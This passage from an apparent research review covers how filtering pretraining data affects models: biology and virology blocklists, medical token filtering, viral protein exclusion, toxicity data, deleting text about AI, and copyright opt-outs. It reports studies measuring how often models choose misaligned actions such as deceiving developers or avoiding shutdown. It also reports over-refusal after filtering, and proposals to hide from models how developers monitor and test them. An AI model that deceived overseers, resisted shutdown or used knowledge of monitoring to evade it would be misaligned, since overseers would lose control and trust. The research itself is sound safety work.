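The strong filter skips the classifier and deletes everything the blocklist catches, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The weak filter does the same in pretraining but uses the classifier in the annealing stage, where it deleted 4.96%. The researchers replaced those documents with others that the blocklist had caught but the classifier had cleared, so that the share of scientific text stayed about the same.

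The blocklist is crude. It includes "bioinformatics" and "Taq DNA polymerase", an enzyme that laboratories routinely use to copy DNA. On a set of labelled documents, it flagged 98% of the on-target ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on target. A second test used only scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. The scores on that test imply that the blocklist flagged just over half of the off-target documents, which were mostly about ordinary biology.

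Precision on the real corpus was probably much lower, because target documents are rarer there than in the test sets. With the classifier's threshold at 0.5, the two-stage filter deleted only 0.94% of the pretraining documents. If that classifier is roughly right, about eight in nine of the documents the strong filter deleted were harmless. Casper and colleagues cited the strong filter for discarding many benign documents.

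The classifier also flags harmless documents, because the researchers set its threshold very low (0.0105) to avoid missing anything. A random sample of what the weak filter removed from the annealing data included a report on oil prices during the pandemic, an article about a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about making software harder to reverse-engineer.

### Effects on the target, on school biology and on unrelated tests

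The table shows the percentage of correct answers. For the first row, O'Brien and colleagues left out 405 questions that three other language models had answered correctly without seeing the question. For the second row, they hid the answer choices from the model and checked which answer it gave the highest probability. The last column is for a model whose data went through both stages throughout training.

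| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter | Both stages throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, harder to guess | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 | 35.3 |
| WMDP-Bio, choices hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 | 25.7 |
| MMLU (57 school, college and professional subjects) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 | 43.9 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 78.4 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 | 51.8 |
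| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 | 55.4 |

The filtered models did much worse on the knowledge the filter targeted, scoring close to the 25% expected from guessing when the answer choices were hidden. The researchers checked that the drop didn't come from deleting exam-like documents. Extra training on 98,764 multiple-choice documents raised the scores of a filtered and an unfiltered model by about two points each, so the gap remained. The filtered models still did well on questions about biology papers when the prompt included the abstract.

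O'Brien and colleagues tested benign biology with MMLU's high-school and college biology questions, which cover knowledge a filter should keep. They counted these among their general tests, on which they described the effect of filtering as minor. They found no net loss on the unrelated tests, and the average over the last four rows of the table was slightly higher with the weak filter (57.9) than with no filter (56.1).

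### What these tests could detect

MMLU has only 454 questions on high-school and college biology, so a five-point gap between two models could easily be chance. The overall MMLU score is no better at detecting a loss of biology knowledge, because those questions make up about 3% of the test. A ten-point fall in biology would lower the total by only 0.3 points.

The tests also focus on school biology, where damage is less likely because many web pages cover it without mentioning an obscure virus or a laboratory enzyme. The blocklist flagged over half of the ordinary biology documents in the researchers' own test, so any loss is more likely in research-level immunology, genetics or laboratory methods. O'Brien and colleagues did not test harmless knowledge at that level. Their models may also have been too weak for such a test, since even the unfiltered model got fewer than half of the MMLU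 questions right.

The 1.7-point drop on MMLU for the model trained with the strong filter is hard to interpret. Lower biology scores alone can't explain it, since MMLU's four most biological subjects would have had to fall by more than 30 points each. The two models whose annealing data went through the blocklist alone lost 1.7 and 1.8 points, while the two whose annealing data also went through the classifier lost 0.1 and 1.0. This suggests that filtering with the blocklist alone, the blunter method, removed useful general science late in training. But the replacement documents may have helped the classifier models, and there was only one model per filter.

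Noise also makes the apparent gains uncertain. The weak filter seems to raise the LAMBADA score by seven points over the unfiltered model's 47.1, but the unfiltered model scored 51.9 in the researchers' separate experiment on multiple-choice training, and most of the gain disappears against that baseline.

All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the filtered ones went through slightly more than one pass of their data. If the deleted documents were of average length, a filtered model trained on about 9% of the remaining text twice. The comparison therefore shows the effect of filtering at a fixed token budget, but the repetition could hide a small loss from the deleted text. A model trained after the random deletion of 8.42% of the documents would have helped to separate the effect of repetition from the effect of losing the flagged text. O'Brien and colleagues caution that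 deleting so much data may change a model in ways that standard tests miss.

### Deleting words instead of documents

A filter that deletes whole documents also deletes their harmless parts. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to avoid this by filtering individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because the models they could train were too small to show dangerous abilities. They wanted to preserve biology, the neighbouring subject. They counted human physiology, virology and neurology as medicine, but not biochemistry and genetics with no medical use.

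Consider a politician's biography with one paragraph about heart surgery. The researchers compared three ways to treat such a text:

- Document filtering either deletes the whole biography or keeps all of it.
- Loss masking keeps the biography but doesn't train the model to predict the medical words. The model still sees them as context for the words that follow.
- Token removal also replaces the medical words with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

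In one corpus of educational web pages, a classifier labelled 18% of the documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Filtering out whole documents would therefore remove about as much non-medical text as medical text. It would also leave medical tokens in many of the remaining documents, because 77% of all documents contained at least one.

Rathi and Radford trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They measured how much filtering reduced medical knowledge by calculating how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. To match the largest filtered models, an unfiltered model would need about 1/30 of the computing if documents had been filtered, and less than 1/7,000 if tokens had been removed. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size.

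On two medical exams, the filtered models scored around chance. They also gave fluent but poor answers to everyday health questions. When asked whether lung cancer can be cured, a model trained with token removal recommended regular "lung cleaning" and keeping the lungs out of sunlight. A model trained with loss masking attributed botulism in adults to bullying and social media. So a model that lacks knowledge of a subject may produce false answers about it instead of "I don't know," unless further training prevents this.

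Token filtering slightly lowered accuracy on biology questions, which lie near the filter's boundary, and had no visible effect on other sciences or non-scientific subjects. The researchers also trained 521-million-parameter models after filtering 3% to 50% of the tokens from the training data. For the same drop in medical performance, token filtering always reduced biology performance less than document filtering did. Harsher filters made the models worse at everything.

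### How much biology goes with medicine?

Small models often score near chance with or without a filter, so accuracy is a poor measure of the filter's effect on them. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) repeated the medicine experiment with models of up to a billion parameters and used a finer measure, the improbability each model assigned to the text of the correct answer. The table shows how much higher this measure was for the paper's largest models after filtering 20% of the tokens than for an unfiltered model. Higher numbers mean more damage.

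| Questions | Document filtering | Token removal |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +1.27 | +3.04 |
| Biology | +0.44 | +1.01 |
| Other subjects | +0.03 | +0.12 |

By this measure, biology had a noticeable loss, about a third as large as the loss in medicine for both methods. At three smaller model sizes, it was between a quarter and about a third as large. Other subjects lost very little at any size, and some scores improved.

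The similar ratios complicate the case for token filtering, which removed more than twice as much medical knowledge as document filtering but also more than twice as much biology. Rathi and Radford's result could still hold, because they compared the methods at equal damage to medicine and measured prediction of biology papers instead of exam answers. Document filtering would have to delete far more text to do as much damage to medicine, and the harm to biology might then grow faster. But Glarou and Jaggi's figures suggest that part of the biology loss comes from losing medicine itself, so even a precise filter would cause some of it.

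Document filtering also made the models slightly better at predicting web pages that passed the filter, probably because all their training was on such pages. Token removal made the models slightly worse at this. One possible reason is that the placeholders take up space in the training data without giving the models anything to learn, and leave gaps in the sentences around them.

### Refusing questions about a deleted subject

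Developers usually want a model to refuse dangerous questions as well as not know the answers. Deleting the subject from the training data might make refusal harder, since the model knows less about what it should refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their 1.8-billion-parameter models to decline consumer health questions and answer ordinary requests. They repeated the training with three seeds and tested the models on new questions of both kinds.

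The models trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered models, but did not refuse noticeably more ordinary requests. Loss masking led to slightly fewer correct refusals than no filtering. The models trained with document filtering did worst, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Tests of scientific knowledge would not reveal this side effect.

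The over-refusal may depend on how the developer teaches refusal. In a second version of the experiment, the models learned to produce a single refusal marker instead of a sentence. The document-filtered model rarely refused ordinary requests and did only slightly worse than the unfiltered model on medical ones, though token removal still did better.

Rathi and Radford suggest that refusal is easy after token removal because the model only has to distinguish words it has trained on from words it hasn't. (Toxicity is different, because toxic text mostly uses words that also occur in harmless text.) This explanation fits document filtering less well, because many of the documents that the filter keeps still contain medical words, which makes unfamiliarity a weaker signal to refuse.

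If a model recognizes deleted topics by their unfamiliarity, that should not help it tell one deleted topic from another. The researchers tested this by training simple classifiers on the internal features of small models. The classifiers separated medical from non-medical text about as well with filtering as without it. After token filtering, they were much worse at separating neurology from infectious disease, and worse than after document filtering. A developer could therefore teach a token-filtered model to refuse all medical questions, but might struggle to make it refuse questions about pathogens while still answering questions about strokes.

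### Narrow and broad filters on Wikipedia

A developer who fears missing dangerous text can widen the filter to cover neighbouring subjects. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured the side effects of doing this with models of 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. They aimed to remove knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. The narrow filter deleted only articles that Wikipedia's topic classifier labelled as biology. The broad filter also deleted articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and the environment. All the models trained for the same number of steps, and the researchers averaged the results over three runs.

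Both filters made the models slightly better at predicting articles on culture, geography, history and society, because the models spent more of their training on those topics. The narrow filter made them worse at predicting articles on adjacent sciences, even though it left those articles in the training data. This is fairly direct evidence that training on biology articles helps models learn about chemistry and medicine.

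The broad filter removed more biology overall because it also removed articles on medicine and the environment, which contain some. It also did much more damage to the adjacent sciences. At any given level of performance on those sciences, the narrow filter removed more biology. The broad filter is therefore a worse choice for developers who care about nearby fields, though it may still suit those who don't.

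Shilov and colleagues propose an alternative called selective gradient masking, which keeps the biology articles but controls where the model stores what it learns from them. In each layer, they reserve one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units for biology. Articles labelled as biology can change only this reserved part of the network. For a sample of the other articles, they switch the reserved part off so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. After training, they set the reserved part to zero.

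The resulting model was worse at biology than either filtered model and fell between them on adjacent sciences. This is probably because articles on medicine or chemistry stay in the training data, while the biology within them tends to end up in the reserved part of the model. The researchers saw this tendency directly in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, where even unlabelled Spanish stories mainly changed the part reserved for Spanish.

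Selective gradient masking reduced performance on general topics about as much as training an unfiltered model with 5% less computing would. This loss must come from the procedure, which limits which parts of the model each article can change. The absence of biology can't be responsible, since deleting the biology articles improved performance on the same topics.

These results all measure how well small models predict text. Shilov and colleagues note that their models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities, and that dangerous material is probably much rarer in real corpora than biology is in Wikipedia.

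### Viral proteins

Text about biology is hard to sort, but databases record which organism a protein comes from. Several developers of biological models have used these records to leave viruses out of their training data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on models that learn to fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences. They trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and any closely related non-viral proteins (4.8% of the entries). Their narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11%).

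Filtering barely affected predictions for non-viral proteins, changing the models' average error by at most 0.008 nats, the unit of prediction error here. With 3,000 test sequences, the researchers could rule out an average change of more than 0.02 nats. In models with 650 million parameters, the narrowest filter raised the error on viral proteins by 0.102 nats and the broadest by 0.161. The broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest, but its effect on viral proteins was only about 1.6 times as large.

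Results were similar on practical tasks. In one test, a model ranks mutations by how much they affect a protein. Removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's average rank correlation with laboratory measurements by 0.124 on 31 viral datasets and hardly changed it on 186 non-viral ones. In another test, predicting which parts of a folded protein touch, precision fell by 2.8 percentage points on viral proteins and rose by 0.6 points on the rest.

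Filtering hurt larger models more on viral mutations, because unfiltered models improved faster with size on these mutations than filtered ones did. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models but only 0.071 for filtered ones. On non-viral mutations, the increases were almost identical, at 0.232 for unfiltered models and 0.231 for filtered ones.

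The damage was very uneven across viruses. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about three-quarters of the largest model's lost ability to predict sequences. The unfiltered models had predicted retroviruses best, so there was more to lose. On mutations in the influenza family, the correlation fell by only 0.018. A developer who looked only at the average might overestimate how much the filter had weakened the model on influenza.

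Narrow filters that removed some viral families also did little harm to a 650-million-parameter model's performance on most of the families left in the data. This matters for legitimate work, such as research on viruses that infect bacteria. Excluding all viral proteins would delete data on those viruses for no obvious safety benefit.

Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and all the models used the same architecture, which is relatively weak on viruses. Their results do agree with earlier work they cite by Hayes and colleagues (2025) on ESM3-open, an openly released protein model whose developers excluded a large set of viral proteins from its training data. Its predictions of mutation effects became substantially worse on viral proteins and only a little worse on others.

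### Distance, precision and granularity

Across these experiments, the loss shrinks quickly with distance from the target. It is largest in medicine, perhaps a third as large in biology, and absent in history. As in a regression, a deletion matters most for similar inputs that few other examples support. Plenty of other sources cover school biology, and most non-viral proteins have many relatives in the data. This suggests that specialised biology is at greatest risk, because only a few papers may cover a given technique.

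A more precise filter deletes fewer harmless documents, such as ordinary biology papers that mention a common enzyme. Filtering by token also keeps the harmless parts of a medical document. But neither can preserve what the targeted text itself teaches about nearby science. Rathi and Radford's definition of medicine includes passages on how the kidney works, so even a perfect filter would delete them, along with the biology they teach.

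That probably explains why biology still suffered when the filter removed individual words, although some of the loss may come from labelling errors, since the token classifier was good but not perfect. O'Brien and colleagues replaced deleted documents with ones that had passed the filter, which gave the model some other material to learn from. Their model with the weak filter scored almost the same as the unfiltered one on MMLU.

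All of this assumes that the dangerous knowledge can be separated from the knowledge around it. Virology and school biology are different enough that a filter can remove much of the first and keep most of the second. Casper and colleagues point to cybersecurity as a harder case, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A filter that kept a model from learning how to break into a system would probably also make the model worse at finding and fixing the system's weaknesses.

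## Does removing bad examples make good behaviour harder to teach?

Toxicity filters target what a model tends to do more than what it knows, since a model can build an insult from ordinary words. Deleting data may be a poor way to change a tendency. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that a model needs toxic examples to learn to recognise toxicity, and that a model that recognises toxicity is easier to train not to produce it.

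The rival view is that a model exposed to less bad behaviour needs less correction. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) partly agree in *Safety Pretraining*, arguing that post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, only suppresses habits from pretraining and leaves them easy to revive. Welbl and colleagues' experiment also supports the rival view, since their filtered models wrote less toxic text. In practice, developers both filter data and teach good behaviour. Reflection AI, for example, filtered Beam's corpus, then trained a separate copy of the model on safety data and merged that copy's behaviour into the final model.

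Both views could be right about different stages of training. Filtering might make a base model (a model before post-training) less toxic but harder to correct afterwards.

### Less toxic output, worse detection

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained language models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4, without its word-list filter, after removing documents whose Perspective toxicity scores exceeded a threshold. The thresholds ranged from 0.95, which kept 98% of the data, to 0.3, which kept 61%. Models trained on heavily filtered data wrote the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying toxic text. The researchers had fine-tuned every model on labelled examples before testing detection, so even training on the task itself did not make up for what the filter had removed.

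The filters also hurt performance on question-answering tasks unrelated to toxicity. Average performance fell by 2.0% at a threshold of 0.5 and by 2.7% at 0.3, though the mildest filter did not lower it. Longpre and colleagues warn that the declines may simply be due to having less training data.

Some of their other results are evidence against that explanation. A filter for low-quality text kept 73% of C4 and raised question-answering performance by 1.2%, while the toxicity filter that kept 76% lowered it by 2.0%. Deleting the *least* toxic 8% of documents raised question-answering performance by 1.7% and produced the best toxicity detection on every dataset.

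The researchers also removed each of the Pile's 22 sources in turn. Removing academic papers (13% of the data) or biomedical papers (15%) changed detection by at most 0.2%, while removing books (7%) lowered it by 1.3%. Books contained far more profanity and sexual content than the other sources, so the loss in detection seems to depend on which text is removed, not how much.

Some of the loss in question answering probably comes from the toxicity filter removing too much, rather than from the absence of toxic text itself. Documents that Perspective rates as toxic also tend to score higher for writing quality, partly because novels contain swearing and sex, so the filter deletes a lot of good prose.

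### Adding toxic text back

Li and colleagues added bad examples instead of removing them. They trained one-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. They raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, with two training runs at each step.

They then tried to remove the toxicity by steering. For each attention head (a small component of the network), they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish toxic from harmless text using only that head's activity. They picked 30 heads and, as the model generated text, shifted each head's activity away from the direction its probe associated with toxicity.

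The table compares models trained with no 4chan text to models trained with 10%. Perspective scores toxicity from 0 to 100. ToxiGen consists of statements about minorities and people with disabilities, and RealToxicityPrompts of openings that tend to elicit toxic continuations. The loss is the model's error in predicting ordinary web text, so a rise shows general damage.

| Steering | ToxiGen, 0% | ToxiGen, 10% | RealToxicityPrompts, 0% | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% | Loss, 0% | Loss, 10% |
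|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the clean model. With steering, it was less toxic at every strength, but medium and strong steering also did more general damage to it, so comparing the models at the same strength overstates its advantage. It is fairer to compare them at similar losses, such as the 4chan model under medium steering (2.85) and the clean model under strong steering (2.88). In that comparison, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). Its advantage on both tests is clear only when the steering is weak.

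The benefit peaked at a 4chan share of 10%. Beyond that, toxicity under steering rose again, though it stayed below the clean model's level.

Li and colleagues also tried two standard kinds of post-training. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, reduced ToxiGen toxicity to 38.9 in the clean model and 26.9 in the model trained with 15% 4chan text. After supervised fine-tuning on example answers, the scores were much closer, at 39.3 and 37.5 respectively. The advantage of toxic pretraining data therefore depends heavily on how the developer corrects the model.

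Li and colleagues kept the amount of C4 fixed, so the models with 4chan text trained on more data overall, and much of the extra data was informal argument. Comparing them with a model trained with the same amount of harmless forum posts instead would show whether the toxicity itself helped.

### A cleaner direction for toxicity

The proposed explanation is geometric. A network represents many features, such as a topic or a tone, as directions in the space of its internal activity. It has more features than dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature,

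**E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, over all j ≠ i,**

where each v is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that the feature is perpendicular to all the others, and a value of 1 means that it shares a line with one of them. If toxicity overlaps with medicine, pushing a model away from toxicity also pushes it away from medicine.

When a model represents more features than it has dimensions, some features must overlap. With N features in M dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by √((N − M)/((N − 1)M)) or more. Li and colleagues built a tiny transformer with 12 features in four dimensions, for which this minimum is 0.43. When they made a few features rare in the training data, those features overlapped more than the rest. Adding examples of them reduced their overlap towards the level of the other features, about 0.8. On this account, filtering makes toxicity a rare feature, so its direction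 overlaps more with those of other features.

The evidence from the language models is less direct. Probes detected toxicity about one percentage point more accurately, on average, in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one, and more heads reached high accuracy. That suggests a clearer representation, but it doesn't show less overlap with other features. The losses in the table even point the other way. Strong steering raised the loss by 0.61 in the 4chan model and by 0.28 in the clean one, although a less entangled direction should make steering less harmful. (The same nominal strength may push the 4chan model further, which would also explain its lower toxicity.)

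The ability to recognise toxicity can't fully explain how well steering works either. The models kept getting better at detecting toxicity as the 4chan share rose to 25%, but steering worked best at 10%. More toxic text probably also strengthens the behaviour that the developer is trying to remove.

### Deleting text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether models behave badly partly because their training data are full of stories and papers about AI systems that behave badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of intelligent machines. This removed 9.3% of the documents in the main training stage, and they repeated remaining documents to make up the difference.

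Two other models were trained on the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents equal to about 1% of the tokens. One model's documents described AI systems acting well in high-stakes situations, and the other's described them acting badly. Another model was trained on the filtered data plus the good examples. All the models then went through the same post-training.

The test gives the model a scenario and two possible actions, one of which is misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action on 2,671 questions drawn from articles and similar sources. The third column is for the post-trained model with a prompt that described it only as an AI assistant, and the fourth is for the same model with "helpful, honest, and harmless" added to that description. The last column is the post-trained model's average score on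 seven capability tests.

| Training data | Base model | Post-trained, AI assistant | Post-trained, harmless assistant | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 41.0% | 33.5% | 49% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 31.4% | 27.7% | 48% |
| Unfiltered plus good examples | 9.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% | 45% |
| Filtered plus good examples | 4.2% | 10.6% | 7.3% | 47% |
| Unfiltered plus bad examples | 50.8% | 26.8% | 20.9% | 46% |

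Filtering helped, as the rival view predicts. It lowered the misalignment rate by 14 percentage points in the base model, and by 10 or 6 points after post-training, depending on the prompt. Some of this reduction may come from the test format. Tice and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50%. The unfiltered model was the most biased by option order, which would pull its score up towards 50% whatever its other tendencies. The researchers also trained only one model on each dataset.

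Adding good examples did far more than filtering. With those examples in the data, filtering lowered the post-trained rates by only about two further points. Tice and colleagues point out that many of the good examples describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it. The filtered model's training data contained almost nothing about AI systems in such situations.

Part of the improvement came from the similarity between the documents and the test. The researchers generated about 2,800 good documents for each article-based question. They generated none for a second set of 1,503 questions drawn from textbooks, and the base model's misalignment rate on that set still fell from 39.6% to 5.9%. But both sets cover the same kinds of risk. Fiction about virtuous AI characters, which resembled the test much less, had a much weaker effect.

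The good examples lowered average capability by four points, most of all on two tests of science questions and physical common sense. When the researchers added the examples only in the last 1% of base training, capability fell by about two points, and the misalignment rate for the "harmless" assistant was still 9.4%. Without repeated runs, it is hard to tell how much of either drop is noise.

The model with bad examples fits Li and colleagues' argument surprisingly well. It was the most misaligned base model in the table, but after post-training it did better than both the unfiltered and the filtered model. But when the bad examples appeared only near the end of base training, the misalignment rate for the "harmless" assistant was 42% or 43%, well above the unfiltered model's. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for this pattern.

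### Bad examples with an explanation

If good documents work partly because they discuss bad options, developers might do better to rewrite harmful text than to delete it. Maini and colleagues tested this with 1.7-billion-parameter models. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained one model only on pages that scored 0. They then gave each model safety training, followed by fine-tuning on school maths problems. These problems contain nothing harmful, but fine-tuning on them tends to make a model refuse harmful requests less often.

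Right after safety training, all the models refused nearly all harmful requests. After the maths training, the model trained on unfiltered data complied with 38.8%, and the model trained only on safe pages complied with 43.8%. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. That may be right, but their filter also removed pages with minimal or mild risk, which took out some useful knowledge. A five-point difference between two models could also be partly chance.

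Adding material back produced larger improvements. Rewriting moderately harmful pages to explain their risks reduced compliance with harmful requests to 33.6%. Turning the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses brought it to 25.1%, and adding educational texts on why such requests are wrong brought it to 20.0%. These additions directly trained the model to refuse, so the results don't prove that the improvement came from exposure to harmful text.

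Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) continued this work at the same model size in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*. They trained models that got the rewritten pages and refusals from the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. With ordinary text generation, the model trained only on safe data was the least safe base model, and those that got the additions after 20% or 60% were the safest. Probes also separated safe from harmful text more cleanly when the additions came earlier, which fits the argument about recognition. But the study had no model trained on the raw data, so it can't show whether deletion is worse than doing nothing.

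Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, training three-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. One model was trained on all the documents, and another on all except those a classifier had marked as harmful, about 5.5% of the tokens. Others were trained on all the documents, with short first-person comments inserted into about a tenth of them to assess the text against a written list of values. All the models then had the same post-training.

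Every model trained with comments resisted attempts to elicit harmful answers better than the filtered and unfiltered models. The model trained with comments throughout also chose the risky option in moral dilemmas 18 percentage points less often than the unfiltered model, while filtering brought no such improvement.

This is weak evidence about deleting harmful text, because the classifier was imprecise and most of what it removed was harmless. A stronger model re-scored samples of the flagged documents and judged 61% of those in the most severe category to be benign, including safety data sheets and source code. It scored 85% of those at the lowest flagged level below the threshold for deletion.

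In a smaller experiment in the same paper, which bears more directly on whether the bad text itself is useful, Minder and colleagues kept the comments but did not train the model to predict the harmful documents that the comments referred to. The model followed the list of values little better than one trained on unfiltered data. The comments alone were apparently not enough, though the model had 1.7 billion parameters and the result may not hold for larger ones.

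### Tendencies and facts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. One reason is that removing bad examples doesn't teach the model a good default behaviour. This doesn't matter for dangerous virology, where a filter succeeds if the model can only guess the answers on a test. But if the model must choose between two options, one of which is to deceive the developers, guessing means it deceives them half the time.

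A model can also rebuild a tendency from the remaining data much more easily than it can reconstruct a missing laboratory protocol from harmless text. Friedrich and colleagues found that image generators could compose unsafe pictures from individually safe parts. Further fine-tuning on only safe pictures raised the rate of unsafe outputs in every model they tested, including those trained on filtered data.

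Recognition differs as well, because toxic requests contain few of the unfamiliar words that probably helped Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models refuse medical questions.

Some text about bad behaviour is still worth deleting because it reveals how developers test and monitor models, which a model doesn't need to know to learn honesty. Rathi and Radford distinguish filtering stories that might shape a model's character from filtering information that would help it scheme, such as how developers set traps to test it. Tice and colleagues likewise suggest removing detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, even while adding examples of good conduct.

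## What does a model lose without copyrighted works?

Safety filters delete text for its content, such as insults or virology, whereas a copyright claim removes whatever a particular owner published, whether it is a recipe, a court report or a study of kidney disease. The removed text is far from a random sample because professional publishers edit their work and supply much of the text in certain fields, genres and languages.

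What a model loses also depends on the rule for choosing what to delete. Under an opt-out rule, the developer keeps everything except text whose owners have refused. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) applied such a rule to a web corpus, and the share of news and technology pages fell slightly while that of personal blogs rose. Under an opt-in rule, the developer uses only text that is out of copyright or that its owners have openly licensed. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) built such a corpus, which is rich in research papers, government documents and code but short of blogs. It includes Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, because the posts carry an open licence, whereas the opt-out rule deletes Stack Exchange because the site blocks AI crawlers.

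### What rights holders have obtained

Website owners mostly opt out through robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages they may visit. *terms.txt* (2026) notes that nothing enforces these instructions, though *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) cites evidence that crawlers run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta obey them. Between April 2023 and April 2024, restrictions on AI crawlers grew from almost nothing to cover more than 5% of the tokens in major web corpora. An opt-out normally affects only later crawls, not older copies of the site or models already trained on them.

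In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in a case against Anthropic that training on copyrighted books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reports. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files. Destroying files keeps them out of future training but does not by itself change an existing model. In its suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, the New York Times has asked that models trained on its articles be destroyed.

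A federal judge found that Ross Intelligence infringed copyright by training its legal research platform on Westlaw material, according to MediaPost's *Thomson Reuters Prevails In Copyright Battle With AI Company* (2025). An appeals court also ruled against Ross, by then defunct, but stressed that the case was not about generative AI, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports. Copyright complaints have also forced whole datasets offline, including the Pile and Books3, a large collection of copyrighted books.

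### The data compliance gap

Fan and colleagues define the data compliance gap as the difference in performance between two models that differ only in their training data, one trained on a full corpus and the other on the same corpus without the sites that have opted out.

Researchers took FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and deleted every site that blocked all crawlers or any of 11 AI crawlers in January 2025. This removed 8% of the tokens. They then trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters each, one on 100 billion tokens from the full corpus and the other on 100 billion tokens from the filtered one. Averaged over ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the first model scored 42.5 and the second 42.8. A third model, whose training data also excluded the pages of 1,158 news publishers (another 4% of the tokens), scored 42.6.

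The filtered model's tiny lead came from Winogrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, on which it scored 5.3 points higher. Without that test, it would have been about 0.3 points behind. The gap is negligible either way, but these models were too weak for the comparison to show much. Both answered 32.0% of the MMLU questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%.

The result also reflects only a change in the mix of text, not in the amount. The filtered corpus still held about 4.5 trillion tokens, 45 times as many as each model used, so other pages replaced the deleted ones. A developer who already trains on all the good text available would also have less text to train on.

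On a separate test of factual knowledge, the filtered model was noticeably worse at recalling facts from tables and lists, and at rejecting false claims written to mislead it. It was no worse on political claims or facts that change over time, even when its training data excluded news publishers.

### Putting medical text back

Fan and colleagues also took models trained on filtered text and, for the last stage of training, added back the deleted pages from one field at a time. The medical pages came from nine sites, including WebMD, Healthline and the journals of the American Medical Association. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, and on a set of claims about health and science. The column headings give the total length of training.

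| Text added in the last stage | PubMedQA, 100 billion tokens | PubMedQA, 1.7 trillion | Claims, 100 billion | Claims, 1.7 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4 | 61.4 | 41.5 | 44.5 |
| Medical | 57.0 | 63.0 | 42.1 | 46.9 |
| News | 57.2 | 61.2 | 41.3 | 44.7 |
| Maths and science | 56.6 | 61.6 | 41.6 | 45.6 |

Adding the medical pages raised the two scores by 1.6 and 2.4 points in the longer training run, more than any other addition, but made little difference in the shorter one. Fan and colleagues conclude that excluding major publishers leaves a model with less biomedical knowledge.

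That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The nine sites supplied about 10 billion tokens. Mixed in at their natural frequency, these made up only about 0.2% of the text in the last stage, which is very little to produce such a gain. A difference of 1.6 points is also about the size of the sampling error on PubMedQA, which has 1,000 expert-labelled questions. And the deletions removed ten times as much medical text as news from the corpus, so the comparison can't show that medicine depends more on its publishers than current affairs does.

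### Copies that stay behind

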